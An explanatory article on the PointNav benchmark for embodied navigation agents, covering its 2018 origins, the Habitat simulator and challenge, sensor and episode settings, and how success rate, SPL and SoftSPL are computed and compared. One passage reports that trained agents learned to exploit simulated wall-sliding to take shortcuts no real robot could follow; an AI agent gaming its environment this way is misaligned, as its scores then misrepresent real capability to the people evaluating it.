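# PointGoal navigation: what the benchmark measures and how to read its success rates

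## What PointGoal navigation is and why it was created

PointGoal navigation (PointNav) is a standard test for embodied agents, which are programs that control a body and perceive the world through its sensors. The agent starts at a random spot in a building for which it has no map, receives the coordinates of a goal relative to that spot, and has to go there and stop. The body is usually virtual and moves through a digital copy of a real home or office. A working group of eleven researchers defined the task in 2018, when navigation studies had become hard to compare, and it was part of a yearly competition from 2019 to 2021.

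AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) gives "Go 5m north, 3m west relative to start" as a typical goal, which the agent receives as numbers. Suppose the agent starts in a bedroom, facing north. The goal is 5.8 metres away in a straight line, about 31 degrees to the left. In the usual version of the task, the agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. If each turn is 10 degrees, three left turns point it almost exactly at the goal, and in an empty hall about 23 forward steps would take it there. But a bedroom wall blocks the way. The camera shows a door on the right, so the agent has to turn away from the goal, go out into a corridor it has never seen, and find a way round, perhaps after trying a room with no second exit. When it arrives, it must issue the stop action, which ends the episode (one trial with a fixed building, starting position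 and goal). The agent fails if it stops in the wrong place or runs out of steps.

The wall is also why PointNav researchers usually measure geodesic distance, the length of the shortest walkable path between two points. In the bedroom example, it might be 11 metres where the straight line is 5.8. An agent pressed against the wall, with the goal half a metre away on the other side, is close to it in a straight line but still has most of the walk ahead. The working group's report, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), used this case to argue for measuring closeness by geodesic distance. The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is also a useful gauge of difficulty. When it is near 1, the agent can walk almost straight to the goal, but when it is well above 1, the agent has to plan a detour.

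The rule by which an agent picks its next action from what its sensors deliver is its policy. In many PointNav agents the policy is a neural network, and the network acquires it by reinforcement learning: the agent acts in training buildings, receives a number called a reward after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, used this reward for every step that does not reach the goal:

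$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t + \lambda$$

Here $d_t$ is the geodesic distance to the goal after step $t$, and $\lambda$ is a small time penalty, set to −0.01. Reaching the goal adds a bonus of 10. A forward step along the shortest path therefore earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, and a turn on the spot earns −0.01. Over an episode the distance terms add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so an agent cannot collect extra reward by walking back and forth. In the bedroom example, an agent that takes the 11-metre route in 64 actions collects about 20.4, and one that wanders for 300 actions before it arrives still collects about 18. Because the reward uses geodesic distance, steps towards the door earn reward even though a reward based on straight-line distance would penalise them for leading away from the goal. In the test buildings the agent receives no reward and relies only on its sensors.

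### Navigation research in 2018

Robots could navigate before 2018, and Anderson and colleagues described two older bodies of work on the problem. Motion planning computes a collision-free path, but it needs a geometric model of the space and usually assumes that the robot's position is known perfectly. Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, builds the map and locates the robot in it, but SLAM research rarely addressed where the robot should go next. Then, within about two years, researchers produced many agents that learned to navigate from experience, along with what Anderson's group called a "plethora of sometimes incompatible task definitions and evaluation protocols".

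Even the meaning of a step varied. Savva and colleagues later recounted that in some experiments the agent jumped between fixed points one to two metres apart, while in others it moved over a grid with one-centimetre spacing and could never collide with anything. Some studies ended an episode and recorded a success as soon as the agent came near the goal, so an agent that passed the goal by chance got the same credit as one that recognised it had arrived. Most importantly, some groups tested their agents in buildings they had never seen, while others trained them for days or weeks in the same scene used for the test. A success rate from the second kind of experiment may reflect a memorised floor plan, and readers could not tell this from the percentages alone.

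The group believed that agreement on tasks and protocols had set off rapid progress in computer vision, and it wanted the same for navigation. Its members came from Intel Labs, Facebook, the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, and many of them had written the papers whose methods they were trying to reconcile. They asked researchers to state which sensors an agent has and how much of the test building it has already seen, to require the agent to signal explicitly when it has finished, and to adopt one main score that accounts for path length.

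They also sorted navigation tasks by the kind of goal. In a PointGoal task, the agent must reach a location, such as the point (100, 300) in metres from a start at the origin. An ObjectGoal task names a category of object, such as a refrigerator, and an AreaGoal task names a kind of place, such as a kitchen. These last two require knowledge that has little to do with movement. The agent has to recognise a refrigerator, and it will search faster if its policy reflects that refrigerators are usually in kitchens. A failed episode can therefore result from poor recognition, poor search or poor movement. Giving the agent a coordinate removes the need for recognition and much of the search, but the agent must still find free space, get around obstacles and choose a route through unfamiliar rooms.

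Anderson and colleagues called the PointGoal task trivial in an empty environment, but beyond the capability of existing systems in realistic, cluttered environments that the agent had not explored. With nothing in the way, the agent can head straight for the goal coordinate, so all the difficulty comes from finding a way through the building.

The argument for a bare coordinate has lasted. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes PointNav as a controlled baseline for studying navigation competence without the confounding effect of complex language. The report's own model also follows spoken-style instructions, searches for objects and drives cars. However, people do not ask for things by coordinates. Savva and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a home robot that has to check whether a laptop is on a desk, and PointNav covers only the walk. A coordinate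 is also useful only to an agent that can keep track of its own position. The early versions of the benchmark provided a perfect simulated position sensor, which made the task much easier.

### The buildings

A simulator computes what the agent's camera would show from any position and what each movement would do. Using one is practical because learning in the physical world can't go faster than real time, and robots are expensive and fragile, as *Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) pointed out. A simulated test is also easy to repeat exactly, which is necessary for a benchmark.

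The obvious worry is that an invented building may be too simple. PointNav research has therefore relied largely on scans of real ones. A camera that records colour and depth captures panoramas from many positions in a building, and software merges them into a textured three-dimensional model. One such digitised building is a scene. Three collections recur throughout the literature. Chang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Matterport3D*, released 90 building-scale scenes, made from 194,400 images. Gibson followed in 2018 with 572 buildings and 1,447 floors. The largest is HM3D, which Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, assembled from 1,000 homes, shops, offices and other interiors in 38 countries. They also measured all three collections by the same method, counting 571 Gibson scenes:

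| | Matterport3D | Gibson, all scenes | Gibson, high-quality scenes | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 90 | 571 | 106 | 1,000 |
| Floor area (m²) | 101,820 | 217,990 | 17,740 | 365,420 |
| Walkable area (m²) | 30,220 | 81,840 | 7,180 | 112,500 |
| Navigation complexity | 17.1 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

Navigation complexity is the largest ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance between any two walkable points in a scene. In a scene with a complexity of 17, two points one metre apart on opposite sides of a wall can be 17 metres apart on foot.

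The separate column for high-quality Gibson scenes matters because a result "on Gibson" may rest on only those scenes, which are small, comparatively easy buildings with less than a tenth of the collection's walkable area. Many Gibson scans have holes in their surfaces that let a simulated camera see into the next room, so Savva and colleagues rated every scene by hand and kept 106 for their PointNav episodes. A test may use even fewer buildings. The standard split of Matterport3D has 61 scenes for training, 11 for validation and 18 for testing.

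### Habitat and its yearly challenge

The 2018 report recommended no particular simulator. PointNav became most closely tied to Habitat, a simulator that Facebook AI Research released with several university partners in 2019. Habitat has two layers. Habitat-Sim loads the scenes and renders the camera images, and a second library, now called Habitat Lab, defines tasks and trains and scores agents. Because the layers are separate, a researcher can run the same task in a different collection of buildings by changing a setting.

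Habitat's main technical advantage was speed. Earlier indoor simulators typically produced tens or hundreds of images per second. Savva and colleagues reported several thousand from a single process and more than 10,000 from several processes sharing one graphics card. Speed mattered because reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience. They trained each agent for 75 million steps, and rendering alone would take almost nine days at 100 images per second, compared with about two hours at 10,000.

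Habitat's developers chose PointNav as their first demonstration and found that the 2018 definition left open choices that affect the results. For example, it did not specify whether the agent receives the goal's coordinates only at the start or gets updated coordinates after every step. The developers chose their own settings for such details, and later work on Habitat largely kept them.

Participants in the challenge that came with the platform uploaded their agents as code, and the organisers ran them in buildings they kept private. In an image-recognition contest, organisers can hand out the test pictures and collect the answers. This wouldn't work for navigation, because each image depends on what the agent did just before, so there is no fixed set of test pictures.

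### From contest to component

The first contest ran from April to May 2019 with PointNav as its only task. According to AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* (2019), the best agent with a depth camera scored 0.948 out of 1 on the path-weighted measure, less than a year after the working group had judged the task to be beyond existing systems. For 2020 the organisers removed the position sensor, added noise to the movements and cameras, and opened a second track for finding objects. Facebook AI (2021) announced a third edition with the same two tasks. That year, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that agents trained on HM3D, with the position sensor, completed every Gibson test episode, and suggested that it might be time to retire that test set. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022) retired the PointNav track but left its evaluation servers open, and AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation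 Challenge 2023* (2023) offered only object goals and goals given as photographs.

Since then PointNav has served mostly as one component of broader work. *ABot-N0* (February 2026) treats point-goal navigation as one of five navigation tasks for a single general model. The Qwen model's training data include 984,000 point-goal samples, generated in Habitat from Matterport3D and HM3D scenes. *FloVerse* (2026) uses the task in Gibson buildings to measure how much a floor plan helps. Its agent's success rate rises from 25.8% without the plan to 42.0% with it. *NavOL* (2026) runs point-goal tests on a 2025 benchmark and still includes DD-PPO, an agent from 2019, among its baselines.

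The most recent of these efforts, *NavArena* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), generates episodes automatically in more than 2,000 scenes. On its PointNav track of 600 episodes, the best model, LoGoPlanner from 2025, succeeds in 67.9%. This figure is not directly comparable with the perfect Gibson result of 2021 because the tests differ. *NavArena* uses new scenes and models it did not train, and its PointNav track counts a success once the agent comes within half a metre of the goal in a straight line, even if it does not stop. *NavOL* requires the agent to stop within one metre, and the original Habitat rules required it to stop within 20 centimetres, measured along the shortest walkable path. Eight years after the working group met, readers again need to know which rules a test used to interpret its PointNav success rate.

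## Setting up the test: sensors, actions and episodes

An evaluator setting up a PointNav test chooses how the agent receives the goal, what it can see, how it moves, how large its body is, and which buildings and routes it will face. Each choice makes the test easier or harder, so two tests that are both called PointNav can differ in difficulty.

### The goal signal

The goal usually reaches the agent as two numbers. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, write them as $(r, \theta)$, where $r$ is the straight-line distance to the goal and $\theta$ is the bearing, the angle between the direction the agent faces and the direction of the goal. For a goal $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left,

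$$r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}, \qquad \theta = \arctan(y/x)$$

so the goal in the bedroom example, 5 m ahead and 3 m to the left, has a distance of 5.83 m and a bearing of 31 degrees to the left.

Both numbers are relative to the agent's body, so they change as it moves. If the agent turns left by an angle $\varphi$ and then moves forward by $s$ metres, the goal's new position is

$$x' = x\cos\varphi + y\sin\varphi - s, \qquad y' = -x\sin\varphi + y\cos\varphi$$

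For a left turn of 30 degrees followed by a step of 0.25 m, this gives:

| | Ahead (m) | To the left (m) | Distance (m) | Bearing (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.83 | 30.96° |
| After the turn | 5.83 | 0.10 | 5.83 | 0.96° |
| After the step | 5.58 | 0.10 | 5.58 | 1.01° |

The turn changes only the bearing. The step shortens the distance by 25 cm and makes the bearing slightly larger, because the goal is still 10 cm off to the side.

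In the easier version of the task, a simulated GPS+Compass sensor makes this update unnecessary. It reports the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start, and the program uses these to calculate $r$ and $\theta$ after every action. The readings stay exact even after a long path with many collisions. No real sensor does this indoors, and Kadian and colleagues note that perfect indoor localisation is an open research problem. Even with this sensor, $r$ is a straight-line distance, so it rises when the agent correctly moves away from the goal to reach a door.

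Without the sensor, the agent receives 5.83 m and 31 degrees once and has to update them itself as it moves. Savva and colleagues point out that this is no handicap as long as every movement is exact and nothing gets in the way, since the arithmetic above then gives the right answer. But if the agent attempts a 25 cm step toward the goal and a wall stops it after 5 cm, the goal is 5.78 m away, while an agent that relies only on its commands will calculate 5.58 m. That 20 cm error equals the whole success radius in the original Habitat rules.

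Savva and colleagues therefore separated the task from the sensors. In their definition, the task supplies the goal once, at the start, and anything that keeps it up to date counts as part of the agent's equipment. This fits Anderson and colleagues' request that researchers declare an agent's sensors. In the instructions for the 2019 contest, *habitat challenge*, the organisers instead described the goal as relative to the agent's "current location" and promised updated coordinates throughout the episode. In 2020 they changed the wording to relative to the start. If a paper uses only one of these phrases, a reader can usually infer from it whether the agent had a perfect position sensor.

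### Camera, movement and body

PointNav agents may have a colour camera, a depth camera, both or neither. Agents with neither are called blind agents and serve mainly for comparison. A depth image records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, so it shows directly where there is room to move, which an agent with only colour has to infer. In the 2019 contest, the team that won with colour and depth scored 0.948. It also won with colour alone, but AI Habitat lists that score as 0.805. In experiments by Savva and colleagues, however, agents with depth alone did better than agents with depth and colour, probably because houses look so different from one another that an agent can easily learn the appearance of its training buildings instead of something that works in other buildings.

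The camera's direction also matters. The original Habitat camera points straight ahead with a 90-degree field of view, so the agent cannot see the floor just in front of it. Saurabh Gupta, a member of the 2018 working group, found that the agent could not see obstacles within 1.25 m, or five forward steps, and kept running into them. Gupta's program detected these collisions by comparing the goal coordinates before and after a step, then turned the agent round, moved it back 1.25 m and planned again. With this and several other fixes, it succeeded in 97.6% of validation episodes. This method depends on GPS+Compass, which in effect serves as a bump sensor.

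The standard actions are the four from the bedroom example: a 25 cm step forward, a left turn, a right turn and stop. Each turn was 10 degrees in the first Habitat experiments. AI Habitat's page for the 2020 contest lists the 2019 angle as 30 degrees, but the 2019 instructions and Savva's paper both give 10. Kadian and colleagues raised the angle to 30 degrees when they moved to a physical robot, because the robot's estimate of its position got worse each time it stopped and started, and larger turns mean fewer stops.

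An agent with 30-degree turns can turn 180 degrees in 6 actions, while one with 10-degree turns needs 18. But with 30-degree turns, the agent's closest available heading can be up to 15 degrees off the direction of the goal. In the worst case it has to zigzag, which makes even an unobstructed route 3.5% longer than a straight line. With 10-degree turns, the route is at most 0.4% longer.

The usual limit on an episode is 500 actions, which is generous. Savva and colleagues ran a near-perfect planner through their validation episodes, and it needed a median of 60 actions in Gibson buildings, with a maximum of 207, and a median of 90 in Matterport3D, with a maximum of 281. An agent can therefore make several wrong turns, search a dead end and still reach the goal within the limit. Kadian and colleagues, who tested in a small laboratory, allowed only 200 actions and capped collisions at 40 to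 protect the robot. With a 200-action limit, even the near-perfect planner would have failed on the longest routes in both Gibson and Matterport3D.

The agent's body is a cylinder, and its width determines which gaps it can get through. In Savva's experiments it was 20 cm wide and 1.5 m tall, which matches no common robot. The 2020 contest used the dimensions of LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot that is 36 cm wide. Only the narrower cylinder fits through a 30 cm gap between a bed and a wardrobe. According to AI Habitat, the change made many of the 2019 episodes impossible, so the organisers had to generate new ones.

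The success radius often depends on body size as well. Anderson and colleagues recommended twice the body's width, which would be 40 cm for the thin cylinder. Habitat used twice the body's radius, or 20 cm. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), which tested its agents on the four-legged robot Spot, used half the length of the robot's body.

### PointNav-v1 and PointNav-v2

Most results published before 2025 use one of two sets of these settings. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) use the names v1 for the idealised settings of 2019 and v2 for the realistic settings that the contest introduced in 2020.

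| | PointNav-v1 | PointNav-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn angle | 10° | 30° |
| Movement | exact | noisy, modelled on LoCoBot |
| Colour and depth images | exact | noisy |
| Position sensor | GPS+Compass | none |
| On hitting an obstacle | slides along it | stops |
| Agent radius | 0.10 m | 0.18 m |
| Success threshold | 0.20 m | 0.36 m |
| Camera | 1.5 m high, level, 90° view | 0.88 m high, tilted 20° down, 70° view |

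To make movements noisy, each time the agent acts the simulator draws the actual displacement from a distribution that another group had fitted to motion-capture measurements of a LoCoBot. A command to go forward 25 cm may move the agent 23 cm and turn it slightly. The errors add up, so two runs of the same sequence of actions can end in quite different places.

With sliding, an agent that hits a wall at an angle moves along it and keeps part of its forward motion. Simulators adopted sliding from video games, where it makes a character easier to steer. It makes corners and doorways easier to get past, and trained agents learned to exploit it to take shortcuts that no robot could follow. In v2, the agent stops when it hits a wall, as a robot would.

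These changes contribute very unequally to the difficulty of v2. When Partsey and colleagues restored GPS+Compass but kept the noise and the stricter collisions, their agent succeeded in 99.8% of the Gibson validation episodes. The missing position sensor therefore accounts for almost all of the added difficulty, as measured by success rate. The larger success threshold makes v2 a little easier, since a circle with a radius of 36 cm has more than three times the area of one with a radius of 20 cm.

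Noise does affect SPL, the score that also accounts for path length. Partsey and colleagues wrote a planner that had the full map of the building and always chose the movement that brought it closest to the goal. It reached an SPL of only 84%, because noisy steps pushed it off the shortest path and into obstacles, and it had to free itself. The planner looks only a few moves ahead, so a better one might score somewhat higher. Their learned agent, with its position sensor restored, scored 80%, close to the planner's result with a map. In the 2019 contest, which used v1 rules, an SPL of 80% would have placed seventh in the depth track.

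### Generating the episodes

An evaluator now needs start and goal positions, usually about a thousand pairs for a test. Savva and colleagues generated theirs in five steps, and later Habitat work has largely copied them:

1. Pick a start position and a heading at random, with every walkable point on the floor equally likely.
2. Pick a goal on the same floor.
3. Check that a walkable path connects the two points.
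4. Keep the pair only if the shortest path is between 1 and 30 m long.
5. Discard most of the pairs whose shortest path is nearly straight.

Keeping each episode on one floor makes sense because a distance and a bearing don't show whether the goal is upstairs. The path check is necessary because scans are imperfect. A crack in the scanned floor can split a room into two areas that look connected in the images, but the agent can't cross between them.

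The last step has the most influence on the scores. It removes most start-goal pairs that are nearly straight, meaning that the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is between 1 and 1.1. If the goal is 5.83 m away and the shortest path is 6.2 m, the ratio is 1.06 and the pair will probably be removed. If the path is 11 m, the ratio is 1.89 and the pair is kept. In Gibson buildings, the filter reduced the share of nearly straight episodes from 37% to 10%. Savva and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had done this, and that all the scores looked inflated without it.

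A hypothetical agent might succeed in 95% of nearly straight episodes and 60% of the rest. Its success rate would be 0.37 × 95 + 0.63 × 60, or about 73%, on unfiltered episodes, and 63.5% on filtered ones in the same buildings.

The resulting sets of episodes look like this, with training, validation and test figures in that order:

| | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 72 / 16 / 10 | 58 / 11 / 18 |
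| Episodes | 4.9 million / 1,000 / 1,000 | 4.8 million / 495 / 1,008 |
| Mean shortest path (m) | 6.9 / 6.5 / 7.0 | 11.5 / 11.1 / 13.2 |

The rules were identical for both collections, but the average test route is almost twice as long in Matterport3D as in Gibson because the buildings are bigger. A 30 m limit makes little difference in a small flat where no two points are that far apart. The table also shows that a test of a thousand episodes can involve very few buildings. With ten Gibson scenes, each building supplies about a tenth of the score on average, so one awkward floor plan can noticeably change the result.

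Other groups have sampled episodes differently. For their standard scenarios, Anderson and colleagues required at least 1 m between start and goal but set no upper limit and did not filter out straight routes. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes the reverse of Habitat's filter for part of the training data, with 348,000 samples taken from routes with a ratio of at most 1.15 so that the model would learn simple approaches first. Another 174,000 samples have routes of 0.5 to 6 m through cluttered rooms, and 400,000 have routes of 6 to 10 m that often lead through several rooms. This makes sense as a curriculum, but a test built from the first group would be far easier than Habitat's episodes and would still be PointNav.

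### Hidden buildings and limited attempts

The buildings in a test should be new to the agent and ideally also to its developers. If developers can run their agent in the test buildings, they can keep adjusting it until it does well there. The contest organisers chose Gibson over Matterport3D because Gibson's raw models were not public, so they could hold some back. Matterport3D's full scans were already public.

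Participants received the training and validation buildings. The organisers split the hidden test buildings into two groups, test-standard and test-challenge. In 2020 a team could submit an agent to test-standard up to 10 times a day, and AI Habitat wanted papers to cite the resulting public ranking. Results on test-challenge determined the winners. Each team could submit to it 5 times in total, only the best submission counted, and the organisers kept the results secret until the final workshop.

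There were two groups to limit the effect of luck. The public ranking was open for about three months, long enough for one team to make some 900 attempts. Even if none of the changes between attempts improved the agent, the best of 900 scores would be well above the average by luck alone. With 5 attempts, luck would raise the best score much less.

Hidden tests need someone to run the servers, and many papers report validation results instead. The 99.8% that Partsey and colleagues report is a validation result. They also used validation scores to choose which version of the agent to continue training, so the figure may be slightly high, though with so few failures left it can't be far off.

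The setup also includes a time limit. In 2019 an agent had 30 minutes for 1,000 episodes, or 1.8 seconds for each. In 2020 it had 24 hours for 1,000 to 2,000 episodes on the same type of machine, or at least 43 seconds for each. A method that builds a detailed map and plans carefully at every step might be too slow for the 2019 limit but fit easily within the 2020 limit.

### Setups in 2025 and 2026

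Most recent work no longer uses v1 or v2. Many groups now use Isaac Sim or Isaac Lab, Nvidia simulators that model the physics of a robot's body, so a legged robot can stumble or fall. The four actions are also gone. In *NavDP* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the agent takes in a colour and depth image and produces a short path of 24 waypoints, which a controller converts into forward and turning speeds. Its depth camera has a range of only 3 m. *NavOL* trains the same model further, and *X-NavDP* (2026) tests agents on three kinds of robot.

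| | Cai and colleagues | *NavOL* | *X-NavDP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scenes | hospital, office, warehouse and three replicas of real spaces | 8 furnished interiors | 20 homes and 20 commercial buildings |
| Simulated robots | Dingo (wheeled), Go2 (four-legged), Galaxea R1 | Dingo | Dingo, Go2, G1 (humanoid) |
| Success | within 1 m, slower than 0.5 m/s | stops within 1 m | within 0.5 m |

Cai and colleagues place the goal 3 to 15 m from the start. *NavOL* instead sets difficulty by the number of corners on the planned route and uses 100 start-goal pairs per scene, from easy to hard. An episode counts as a failure if the agent gets stuck after a collision.

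Habitat-era agents do very badly under these conditions. DD-PPO, the 2019 agent that *NavOL* includes for comparison, succeeds in 99% of episodes on the Gibson test under v1 rules, according to Partsey and colleagues, but in 2.9% on *NavOL*'s own benchmark. Cai and colleagues tested a PointNav policy from Habitat and found success rates of 44.6% on the wheeled robot, 14.6% on the four-legged one and 7.0% on the Galaxea R1. They attribute the low rates to the robots' realistic motion. These results show that the 99% score depended heavily on the setup that produced it. They are weak evidence of how well the older agents find their way, because nobody had adapted those agents to the new cameras, bodies and controls.

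The agent of Cai and colleagues offers a fairer comparison because it was well suited to this kind of simulator. *NavOL* tested it on two benchmarks with the same success rule. It succeeded in 77.8% of episodes on Cai and colleagues' own benchmark and in 42.2% on *NavOL*'s. The benchmarks differed mainly in their buildings and routes, since *NavOL* had deliberately chosen large, cluttered scenes.

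*NavOL* also reports that some start positions in the easier benchmark make the robot fall or collide immediately. Habitat's check that a path exists will not catch this, because a cylinder may be able to follow a path from a position where the robot would fall on its first step. An evaluator can find such episodes by first running every episode with a planner that has the full map and the same robot body. If the planner can't finish an episode either, an agent's failure on it is not evidence that the agent navigates badly.

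## Scoring an episode and a whole test

The evaluator needs a rule for what counts as reaching the goal and a way to combine a thousand outcomes into a score. Nearly all PointNav scores use the same two measurements from each episode: the agent's distance from the goal when it stopped, and how far it had travelled by then.

### Why the agent has to stop

An episode fails if the agent never issues the stop action, even if the agent ends on the goal. Anderson and colleagues wanted this rule to exclude agents that "merely stumble upon the goal", and they regarded stopping as a sign that the agent understood it had arrived. A correct stop may not show understanding, but the rule does change the scores.

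The oracle success rate leaves out the requirement that the agent stop at the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines it as the share of episodes in which the agent was close enough to the goal at any moment. Subtracting the ordinary success rate from it gives the share of episodes in which the agent got close enough but failed to stop there.

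An agent can get close to the goal much more often than it succeeds. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 episodes of an agent searching for named objects. The agent came within 25 cm of a valid stopping point in 76% of them but succeeded in only 52%. In 536 of the 719 episodes where it got that close but failed, it ran out of steps without issuing a stop. In the other 183, it stopped somewhere else. The same kind of agent succeeded in 89% of episodes when it received correct information about which objects were in view and how far away the goal was.

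A PointNav agent with GPS+Compass can stop when its distance reading is small enough, unless a wall separates it from the goal, whereas an object-seeking agent has to recognise its goal. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) say in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* that the sensor makes it trivial to know when the agent has arrived. Without the sensor, deciding when to stop becomes one of the hardest parts of the task.

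### The success threshold

An episode is a success if the agent stops at a geodesic distance of at most $\tau$ from the goal. Habitat set $\tau$ to twice the body's radius, half the working group's recommendation of twice the width:

| | Body radius | Habitat's threshold | Threshold under the 2018 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 2020 | 0.18 m | 0.36 m | 0.72 m |

Other navigation tasks are far more lenient. When the agent follows directions given in everyday language, the usual threshold is 3 m, according to the 2026 survey.

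Even a small change in the threshold can matter because trained agents don't necessarily aim for the centre of the zone. Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021), in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, noticed that theirs tended to stop along the edge. This is what one would expect if the reward for stopping is the same everywhere inside the zone and every extra step costs a little. But an agent that has to estimate its own position will then often stop just outside. Grande and colleagues multiplied the reward for a successful stop by

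$$e^{(\tau - d)/\tau}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal. The factor is 1 at the edge and about 2.7 at the centre. Under the realistic 2020 rules, the success rate rose from 23.1% to 26.7%. With exact movements and cameras, but still no position sensor, it hardly changed (75.0% to 75.1%).

An agent that usually stops 30 cm from the goal will do well with a 36 cm threshold and fail almost every episode with a 20 cm one. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting results over a range of thresholds, which would show this difference. Doing so requires no extra episodes, since the evaluator only needs the final distance to the goal from each one.

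### SPL, SoftSPL and final distance

The success rate says nothing about how the agent got there. The working group's main score, success weighted by path length (SPL), adds this. Each episode scores

$$S \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell$ is the geodesic distance from start to goal, and $p$ is the length of the path that the agent actually took. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. The cap at 1 is there because an agent can stop at the near edge of the success zone. On a 2 m route it might walk only 1.8 m, and without the cap it would score 1.11 for that episode.

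Datta and colleagues introduced SoftSPL, which replaces the yes-or-no success with the fraction of the distance that the agent covered. An episode then scores

$$\left(1-\frac{d}{\ell}\right) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

where $d$ is the geodesic distance that still separates the agent from the goal at the end. SoftSPL is again the average over all episodes. The third common measure, distance to goal, is just the average of $d$.

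In an example test of four episodes, the agent stops exactly on the goal in the first three. In the fourth, it walks straight towards a goal 10 m away and stops half a metre short.

| Shortest path (m) | Agent's path (m) | Final distance (m) | Success | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
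| **Average** | | 0.125 | 75% | 0.575 | 0.81 |

The fourth episode shows why Datta and colleagues wanted another measure. An agent that stops 14 cm outside a 36 cm success zone gets an SPL of zero, the same as one that never moves.

A reader who has both the success rate and SPL can divide one by the other. In the example, 0.575 / 0.75 = 0.77, which is the average efficiency of the successful episodes alone. (The three values are 1, 0.8 and 0.5.)

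In published results the measures can point in opposite directions. These four agents come from Datta and colleagues' experiments:

| | Success | SPL | SoftSPL | Final distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact movement, position sensor | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.39 |
| Exact movement, no position information | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.57 |
| Noisy movement, classical map and planner | 70.0% | 0.267 | 0.301 | 1.75 |
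| Noisy movement, learned agent with visual odometry | 6.0% | 0.047 | 0.576 | 1.84 |

The agent without position information fails almost every episode, but its SoftSPL shows that it usually travels most of the way by a fairly direct route and then stops in the wrong place.

The two agents with noisy movement are harder to rank. The classical one succeeds far more often, but its average efficiency on successful episodes is only 0.38. Datta and colleagues attribute the low efficiency to its hand-written movement rules, which include a random action one time in ten to free itself when stuck. The learned agent takes much better routes but almost never stops within 20 cm of the goal. Their average final distances are almost the same, but the classical agent's failures end much farther from the goal. Since its successes all ended within 20 cm, its failures must have ended more than 5 m away on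 average, while the learned agent's failures averaged under 2 m.

Grande and colleagues propose that, for agents without a position sensor, SPL mainly reflects how well the agent keeps track of its position, and SoftSPL how well it navigates. Their results fit this, since adding training objectives that taught the agent to track its position raised SPL a lot and SoftSPL much less. The classical agent fits less well because its low SPL comes largely from its winding routes.

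SoftSPL gives the same score, 0.5, to an agent that stops halfway along a perfect route and one that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary. It can also be lower than SPL, because SPL treats a stop anywhere inside the zone as complete, while SoftSPL deducts for the remaining distance. On a 5 m route, stopping 20 cm from the goal lowers SoftSPL by 4%. The agent that Partsey and colleagues tested with a position sensor under the 2020 rules had an SPL of 79.8% and a SoftSPL of 77.0%.

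Habitat's software uses the measures for success and distance to goal to calculate SPL, according to AI Habitat's *habitat.tasks.nav.nav.SPL class*. Changing the success threshold therefore also changes SPL.

### What a single SPL figure can hide

An SPL of 0.5 can come from an agent that follows the shortest path in half of the episodes and fails in the rest, or from one that always arrives but walks twice as far as it needs to. Anderson and colleagues gave both cases when they proposed the measure. The second agent is far more useful for most practical purposes, so SPL should always come with the success rate. SPL can also distinguish between agents that almost always succeed. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained one agent with a colour camera and one with a depth camera. The colour agent reached the goal in 99.1% of validation episodes with an SPL of 0.929, and the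 depth agent in 99.9% with an SPL of 0.959.

Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *ObjectNav Revisited* that the same mistake lowers SPL less on a long route. A one-metre detour lowers the score of a 10 m episode to 10/11, or 0.91, and that of a 2 m episode to 0.67. On a route of average length, the same detour gives a score of 0.88 in the Gibson test set and 0.93 in Matterport3D. Batra and colleagues conclude that SPL cannot be used to compare results across datasets whose routes differ much in length. Longer routes also offer more chances to go wrong, so a higher SPL in Gibson, where routes are shorter, doesn't show that the agent navigated more carefully there.

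SPL also does not penalize turning. An agent can spin in a full circle to look around before every step without lowering its score, as long as it stays within the action limit. Batra and colleagues consider this partly an advantage, because a path length in metres does not depend on the set of actions and can be compared across robots. Waiting does not lower the score either, nor does bumping into furniture if the path stays short. Where the simulator allows sliding, the recorded path may even cut through a wall.

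### How high SPL can go

SPL compares the agent with a planner that has the whole floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues call it a "highly punitive metric" because one wrong turn at a junction lowers the score, even if nothing the agent could see showed the right way. They add that a perfect score may be impossible in a new building, and certainly would be if an adversary designed the building.

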